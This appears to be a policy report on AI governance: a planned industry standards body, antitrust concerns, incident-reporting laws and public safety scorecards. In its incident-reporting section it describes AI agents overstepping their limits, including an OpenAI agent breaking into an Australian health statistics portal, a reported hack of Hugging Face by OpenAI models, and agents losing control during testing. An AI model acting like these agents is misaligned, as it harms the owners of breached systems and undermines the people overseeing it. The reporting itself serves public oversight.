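The Forum publishes guidance but has never claimed the power to punish members that ignore it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which originated in a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, is supposed to be more forceful. That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within as little as six months. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

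OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The essay probably did more to speed up the plan than to start it, since OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

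The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, gives the fullest account of how that plan failed. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

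According to 李's account, the Authority would have four main tasks:

- support tests of models by outside bodies before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- accredit independent auditors.

The Authority would also decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. The planners haven't agreed on whether it should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some of the planners doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complicated models.

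Accreditation may be the most valuable of these tasks, because a company can currently choose its own evaluator and decide whether that evaluator is good enough. The companies have promised the White House that they will have outside evaluation partners by 31 December, so they will probably choose them before the Authority can accredit anyone.

The planners have discussed well-known candidates for the leading posts, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Joe Biden's former science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is among the possible scientific advisers, although they hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but the Authority would need a rule to keep her out of decisions about accrediting METR or its competitors.

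As of early December 2026, the Authority is still a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published in September, gave a launch target of the end of 2026 or early 2027. None of the three companies appears to have announced its launch since then, so any claim that it formally launched in October is unconfirmed.

### How it would compare with FINRA

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority is modeled on FINRA, the US financial industry's self-regulator. FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes rules for brokers and inspects them. Under the current plan, the Authority would be weaker than this comparison suggests.

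| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Guidance, grants and information sharing | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Rules, exams and inspections for brokers |
| Who belongs | Six AI companies | Undecided | Nearly all US brokers that deal with the public |
| Must they join? | No | No law would require it | Yes, by law |
| Penalties | None announced | Not yet set out | Fines, suspensions and bans |
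| Government supervisor | None | None at first | The Securities and Exchange Commission |

FINRA's power comes mostly from the law. A broker that leaves FINRA to escape a fine generally loses the right to deal with the public, but a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also reject FINRA's rules if they favour large brokers over small ones. Without a similar supervisor, a small AI company that thought the Authority's rules were unfair could complain to the Authority or go to court.

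Meta and many developers of open models are expected to stay outside the first round of evaluations. This would leave a large gap, because the Authority would at first miss some releases that can't be reversed. These developers' models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough, but the planners haven't settled who can be a member.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

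US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Lehane said the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

They may both be right, because "safety" covers very different conversations. If Corvid sends a rival a jailbreak, it is doing much what banks and software companies do when they warn each other about hackers. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise concerns. But if Corvid and its rivals agree that none of them will release a new model before March, their customers lose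 the benefit of competition for several months. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are the questions Amodei most needs answered.

Regulators have reacted coolly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would protect the leading firms from new competitors, and on another occasion compared it to digging a moat. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law already allows cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting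 to any frontier company with a concern.

Companies can take up that offer through a business review, in which they describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department is also considering updated guidance. In February 2026, it and the FTC had already begun an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). Most of the experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance.

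Guidance seems the better solution for most of the Authority's work. It could confirm that companies may share jailbreaks and agree on common tests, without giving them general permission to coordinate. It is less likely to satisfy companies that want to agree on a slowdown, because it explains how officials read the law but doesn't stop private citizens from suing.

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's comment that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

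Statements like these are fairly weak evidence of an illegal agreement. Rivals can support the same policy in public without promising each other anything, and Amodei's request for permission suggests he thought the companies hadn't yet made such a deal. But the two comments look bad together, and the suit could discourage executives from discussing a slowdown even in general terms. A company can still slow down alone. OpenAI cancelled its October release and Anthropic delayed its training run without a waiver, and neither needed one if it decided independently.

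### Whether the largest firms should write the rules

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that the rules for such an important technology shouldn't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, *Washington Monthly*, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

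The Authority's rules could hurt competitors without mentioning them. Suppose it required an accredited audit costing $2 million before each major release. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up might have to skip a release. A rule requiring developers to monitor how people use their models would amount to a ban on open models, because OpenAI can monitor use on its own servers but a company that publishes its weights can't. Either rule might still be justified for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the companies making that judgment would also gain customers from the rule.

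Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum is a reasonable example, since it has produced useful guidance and a private channel, but three of its four founders evidently think they need another body.

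Supporters of the Authority can reply that no public body yet has the expertise to do the job. The leading companies know the most about how their models work and fail, so a standard written without them might require useless or outdated tests. The planners' doubts about CAISI's resources support this view, as does the White House's decision to leave the standards to the companies for now.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a government can build expertise if it pays for it and companies provide access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a complex simulated network to test models' hacking skills, and Meserole cited its results to Congress as evidence of what frontier models can do. The shortage at CAISI is partly financial, and Congress could become less willing to provide more money if a private body took over CAISI's work.

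The companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them help draft technical standards, but not to let them control the body that approves those standards. If the Authority opens, its founders could show they take the objection seriously by giving small developers and outside experts a majority on its board, publishing the board's votes, and letting a public agency overrule its decisions.

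## Incident reporting: from the AI Incident Database to legal duties

The Standards Authority's planned jobs include writing rules for how AI developers report incidents. The idea of collecting incidents, including near misses, so that others can avoid repeating them comes from aviation.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots have an incentive to report accidental violations because they can usually avoid a penalty if they do so within ten days.

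Aviation is an imperfect comparison for AI because a flight crew that nearly hits a mountain usually finds out, whereas an AI company may take weeks to notice what one of its agents did.

### How the AI Incident Database works

The Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020. Sean McGregor, who led the project, explicitly modelled it on aviation's records of failure in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021). A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. An event gets in roughly like this:

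1. Somebody submits a link to a report, usually a news article, with a few details such as the date.
2. An editor checks that the report fits the definition of an incident: an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment.
3. The editor opens a new numbered incident or adds the report to an existing one, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident.
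4. The entry names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and whoever was allegedly harmed.
5. Researchers can then classify the incident, using one of several schemes.

The editors put worries about harm that hasn't happened yet in a separate category called issues. They use the word "alleged" because they don't investigate anything themselves.

By late 2025 the database listed more than 1,200 incidents. A hospital that is about to buy a chatbot, for example, can use it to find out what went wrong with other organizations' chatbots. The total can't show how dangerous AI is, because journalists write more about famous companies and nobody counts the times AI worked properly.

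More seriously, a database built on press reports can only include what reaches the press. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The security company Manifold found only 59 publicly reported incidents of agents taking harmful, unintended actions across all companies between July 2025 and September 2026. The two counts use different definitions, but the public record is probably far from complete.

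The incidents that do become public are disclosed late and with many details missing. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median disclosure in Manifold's sample came 70 days after the agent's first action. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, so an engineer would often have little information to help avoid repeating one of these failures.

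### CSET's classification of harm

CSET tried to make the records easier to compare with a scheme that Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). They count something as AI harm only if it has four elements: an entity that was harmed, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. They also separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. They classify tangible harm by whether it occurred, nearly occurred or is only a risk.

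The scheme neatly fits one of the database's earliest entries, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018.

| Element | The Uber crash |
|---|---|
| Entity | Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle |
| Harm | Death, a tangible harm that occurred |
| AI system | Uber's experimental self-driving software |
| Link | The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and might have avoided her if it had |

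With enough cases classified this way, a researcher could count how many deaths involved vehicles or how many near misses happened in hospitals. The classification is much less useful for preventing another crash. Federal crash investigators found that the safety driver was watching a video on a phone and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Most AI incidents have no equivalent investigators.

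CSET's second contribution, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), was about how to collect the reports. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Frase looked at reporting systems in other fields and recommended combining three kinds. Suppose Corvid, the imaginary developer, sells a model that helps hospitals calculate doses. If a wrong dose killed a patient, a *mandatory* report would go to the authorities. If a nurse caught the error in time, the hospital could file a *voluntary* report, as pilots do. If neither the hospital nor Corvid reported the error, the patient's family could file a *citizen* report.

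Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting help fill each other's gaps. Companies have reasons to withhold anything they don't have to report, and members of the public see harms that companies never hear of. But citizens can't report what happens inside a company's test environment, so nearly all reports of those events have to come through the mandatory and voluntary channels.

### What reached the official rules

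Official bodies have since written their own definitions. In February 2025, the OECD published a voluntary common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 create legal reporting duties, but they differ a lot in what they count as an incident.

| Text | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
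|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Whoever the country or body using it chooses | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
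| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, which a voluntary code extends to serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code says 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

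California's first three categories all require actual harm, according to the definition in the California Assembly's analysis of the law. The fourth doesn't, but *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises it as deceptive behaviour that increases catastrophic risks, which is a high bar. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statutory text at CounselStack, and the 24-hour warning can go to any suitable authority, such as the police.

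The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million. Its first annual summary, due in 2027, will anonymise and combine the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Engineers at other companies will therefore learn less from it than pilots learn from NASA's reports, which leave out names but describe what happened.

The AI Incident Database had some influence here, because the OECD used it as one of four sources for its criteria. The evidence for CSET's influence is more circumstantial. SB 53 has all three of the channels CSET recommended: developers must report on frontier models, the law encourages them to report on other models, and members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes as a hotline. But plenty of older safety systems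 also mix these channels, so lawmakers may have got the idea elsewhere. CSET did not influence the EU's reporting duty, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, before CSET had published either text.

### The intrusion into an Australian health website

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models took actions it "did not intend" and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

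Documents tabled in parliament that November show fairly precisely who knew what. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
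| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Albanese complained about the 84 days between the intrusion and the email. OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for roughly the first 54 days, but it knew for the other 30, and that delay is much harder to excuse. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team knew about the intrusion by then, whether or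 not Altman did.

The government wasn't quick either. It took nine days to get the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident as an AI incident. Australia had no law requiring such reports, and its data-breach law covers personal information, which the agent apparently didn't take. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The EU's reporting duty would be hard to apply to an unreleased model that took aggregate statistics from an Australian agency.

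SB 53 is the closest fit, since OpenAI is a Californian company, but nobody died or was injured. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California had already said that a more serious incident, the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, didn't meet the reporting threshold. The state's November lawsuit over that attack relies instead on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

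If SB 53 had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 26 August, two weeks before it told anyone in Australia. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in California, and the deadline would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't shorten the 54 days before discovery. To do that, a company has to monitor its models. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models live during tests, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)). That is OpenAI's own account, but if it is right, monitoring made far more difference than a 15-day rule would have. OpenAI has also asked California to amend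 SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training and testing for conduct that could breach other people's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### What Australia's Rapid Review recommended

Albanese's department, PM&C, began a review the day after the announcement. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review would assess whether existing laws, reporting rules and information-sharing arrangements were good enough for a cyber incident involving AI. Its scope included both the government's own response and the duties of AI companies.

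On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it kept the findings private. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the important recommendations. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protections for companies that disclose them. Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties, possibly including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

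Most of this is advice to consider measures, so headlines about a new crime were premature. Ministers went further than the review on reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. This would be one of six duties placed on frontier AI companies by legislation planned for 2027, and a new regulator would enforce them.

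Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't said what counts as an incident, what "rapidly" means, or how large the penalties will be. The government also hasn't decided whether it could use a company's own report against that company. A parliamentary committee had asked for limits on such use, similar to the protections aviation offers pilots. The argument for limits is strong for near misses, which the regulator might otherwise never hear about, but weaker when a company knew of an intrusion and waited a month to report it.

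### How narrow the definition should be

In May 2026, a month before the Australian intrusion, the Frontier Model Forum argued that people were confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary, and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

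The Forum worries that a system built to do all three will do each badly. If telling a rival about a jailbreak could trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will share less. If the definition of an incident is too broad, regulators will get so many reports that they miss the serious ones, and if it is vague, companies will interpret it differently. Short deadlines can produce unreliable reports when companies have to state a cause before they have worked it out. The Forum would therefore require reports only for precisely defined events and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing.

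Some of this holds up well. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. No regulator could read a full report on each. The Forum also warned that receiving reports is different from being able to act on them, and Services Australia's inbox illustrates the difference well.

But the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and a warning about the Medicare intrusion would not have reached Services Australia if it had been sent only through the Forum's private channel for members.

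Critics of narrow definitions reply that the thresholds exclude events that should serve as warnings. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says California should have enacted his earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it could count a model acting on its own as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack might well have qualified. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favorable to SB 53 but still concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

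Defining an incident by what the AI did allows a precise definition that doesn't depend on someone being harmed. Three US agencies, including NIST, took this approach in voluntary guidance in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. They define near misses separately. The Medicare intrusion would almost certainly count as a control incident, although it would barely register under CSET's scheme because the known harm was so small.

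The US definition has gaps too. It excludes an agent that misbehaves because an attacker tricked it, even if the agent breaks into someone else's system. The guidance is also mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that this leaves the victims exposed.

The Forum's fear of a flood of reports is a good reason not to send a regulator a full analysis of every strange thing an agent does, but a weak reason not to tell a system's owner that an agent has broken in. A company could send that warning within a day or two, before it knows the cause, and give the regulator a fuller report later. For near misses that affected nobody outside the company, a monthly count with a few detailed examples might be enough.

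## The AI Safety Index and other public scorecards

Public scorecards compare AI companies with each other, usually on their published policies and test results. Their publishers hope that a bad grade will embarrass a company into improving. The best-known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Academics have also scored companies on how well they kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and on how much they disclose about their models.

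### How the institute grades companies

The institute has published four editions since November 2024. The latest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The grading went roughly like this:

1. The institute chose 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, and sorted them into six domains.
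2. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, research papers and news reports.
3. They sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects that companies seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblowing. Five of the nine answered.
4. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They could give the indicators whatever weight they liked.
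5. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

The letter grades follow the scale used in American universities. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3.

In the survey, companies disclose some information they would be unlikely to advertise. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

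### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded six companies. Later scores come from the summer 2025 edition and the two editions after it.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
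| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Comparisons between editions are unreliable because the companies, the indicators and the reviewers all changed. The number of indicators rose from 34 to 35 and then to 37. Two reviewers left the panel after the winter edition and one joined.

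In winter 2025 the institute began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they could judge Chinese companies by the rules those companies face. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in that edition, then fell by more than half in the next. The company's safety practices are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the swings may partly reflect changes in how it was assessed.

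### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, and 2.28, a C, in the summer 2026 edition. A C+ is worth 2.3 points and the institute appears to round down, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's grade.

One reviewer could have caused OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C. If four reviewers graded a domain, changing one of their grades for OpenAI from a C to a B- would have raised its overall score from 2.28 to about 2.31, and it would have kept its C+. The institute calls the 2.28 a C+ in one sentence of the full report and a C in the scorecard.

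Companies with the same letter grade can also have much larger differences in score. In the winter edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, although their scores were 0.36 apart, twelve times the change that later moved OpenAI from a C+ to a C.

The headline results depend on how the institute rounds scores to letter grades. News reports said that no company beat a C+ and that three failed. If the institute had given each company the nearest letter in summer 2026, Anthropic would have had a B-, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and only Mistral would have failed.

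OpenAI's grades fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing but rose in current harms and existential safety, so its total score changed little. The domain grades are therefore more useful than the overall letter for judging whether OpenAI has become safer. The numerical scores are also more informative than the letters, though differences of less than a few tenths of a point probably mean very little.

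### What the reviewers found in summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute gave these domain grades in July 2026:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
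| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

**Risk assessment** covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, and they take long enough that requiring one is a demanding standard. Other gaps are harder to excuse. Almost no company had an independent body review its tests, and OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been broadly used inside the company.

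**Current harms** covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks and, for the first time, serious incidents and military work. xAI failed after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. OpenAI and Google lost marks over lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides.

The Future of Life Institute notes that the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which they criticised over a reported link to an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Yet Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, while xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

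On **safety frameworks**, the five companies that had published one got grades from B- to D, and the other four got a D- or an F. The reviewers marked several frameworks down for weakened pause commitments and unclear authority. At OpenAI, for instance, leaders can override the group that advises them on safety.

The **existential safety** grade reflects whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The highest grade is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI; in the winter edition it was a D. The Future of Life Institute writes on its web page that no company exceeds a C- in this area, which is true but makes the results sound better than they were.

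The reviewers weren't impressed by the leading companies' technical research either. One objected that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". The warning is fair, but detecting a deceptive model would help a company a great deal if it then stopped using the model.

**Governance** covers legal structure and whistleblowing. The institute gave fairly similar scores out of 10 to the whistleblowing policies of Anthropic (5.7), Google (5.6), OpenAI (5.4) and Meta (4.7), but the companies' records differ more. Meta has enforced an agreement that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from criticising the company or promoting her memoir about it, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

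The highest grades were for information sharing. Only Anthropic published both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its chatbot) and a detailed account of how it wants its models to behave. The reviewers criticised Google DeepMind because its chief executive warned publicly about AI while Google resisted regulation.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems. The government set up no way to check whether they did so.

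*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

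The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. This doesn't show that the Forum improved their scores, because a company needs published safety guidelines to join.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored nothing on the three indicators and none of the other five met all three, so the average can't have been higher than 21%. A low score doesn't necessarily mean poor security, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defences.

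A high score can be just as misleading. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made media, partly because half of them made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. The other half still averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues gave points for steps such as developing marks and working on shared standards, but platforms can still remove the marks or fail to display them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

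Stanford's index is narrower than the institute's, since it measures only what companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers ask companies to report on their practices, then score the disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies. Six didn't submit a full report, so the researchers gathered the evidence themselves.

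The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then lost most of that gain in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The new questions in the 2025 edition can't explain all of the fall. AI21 Labs, for example, published its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

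The two indexes rank some companies very differently. Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index but is in the middle group on transparency, where the average score was 36. These rankings are compatible because a company can publish a good safety framework and say almost nothing about its training data. Disclosure of training data matters more to an author in a copyright dispute than to someone worried about biological weapons.

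### Whether the scorecards reward the right things

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish. If Corvid, the imaginary developer, tested its models thoroughly but wrote very little about it, a rival that did half as much testing and documented all of it would probably get the better grade.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It doesn't grade the protection of model weights because companies disclose too little about it.

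Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms, the domain that depends most on how models perform, and an F for risk assessment, which depends on documented testing. The companies may do very little testing, or they may do some that nobody outside can see.

Defenders can reply that secrecy is a failing in a company whose products could cause a catastrophe, because the public can't rely on precautions it has no way to check. The survey also lets a company describe its unpublished practices, which is a good answer to any company that ignored it. Even so, the grades are closer to a measure of how well a company has argued in public that it is safe than to a measure of how safe it is.

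A second objection is that the institute and its reviewers already believe AI is extremely dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious worries about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. The information-sharing domain also includes indicators for whether a company endorses the institute's call to ban superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey.

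The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. The two indicators that serve the institute's own interests also don't seem to have affected grades much. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey, but it still got a D for information sharing.

The reviewers' beliefs probably affect how harshly they grade more than how they rank the companies. A panel that thought extinction was very unlikely might give every company a higher grade for existential safety but would probably still put Anthropic well above Mistral. The institute could make this easier to judge by publishing the individual grades, which it keeps confidential. Wang and colleagues published every score with a justification. Their two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of fairly simple yes-or-no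 questions, so reviewers who give whole domains a letter grade may well disagree more.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and adapt with their own safety controls. It argued that open models also protect the public from a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey, according to a report carried by NDTV.

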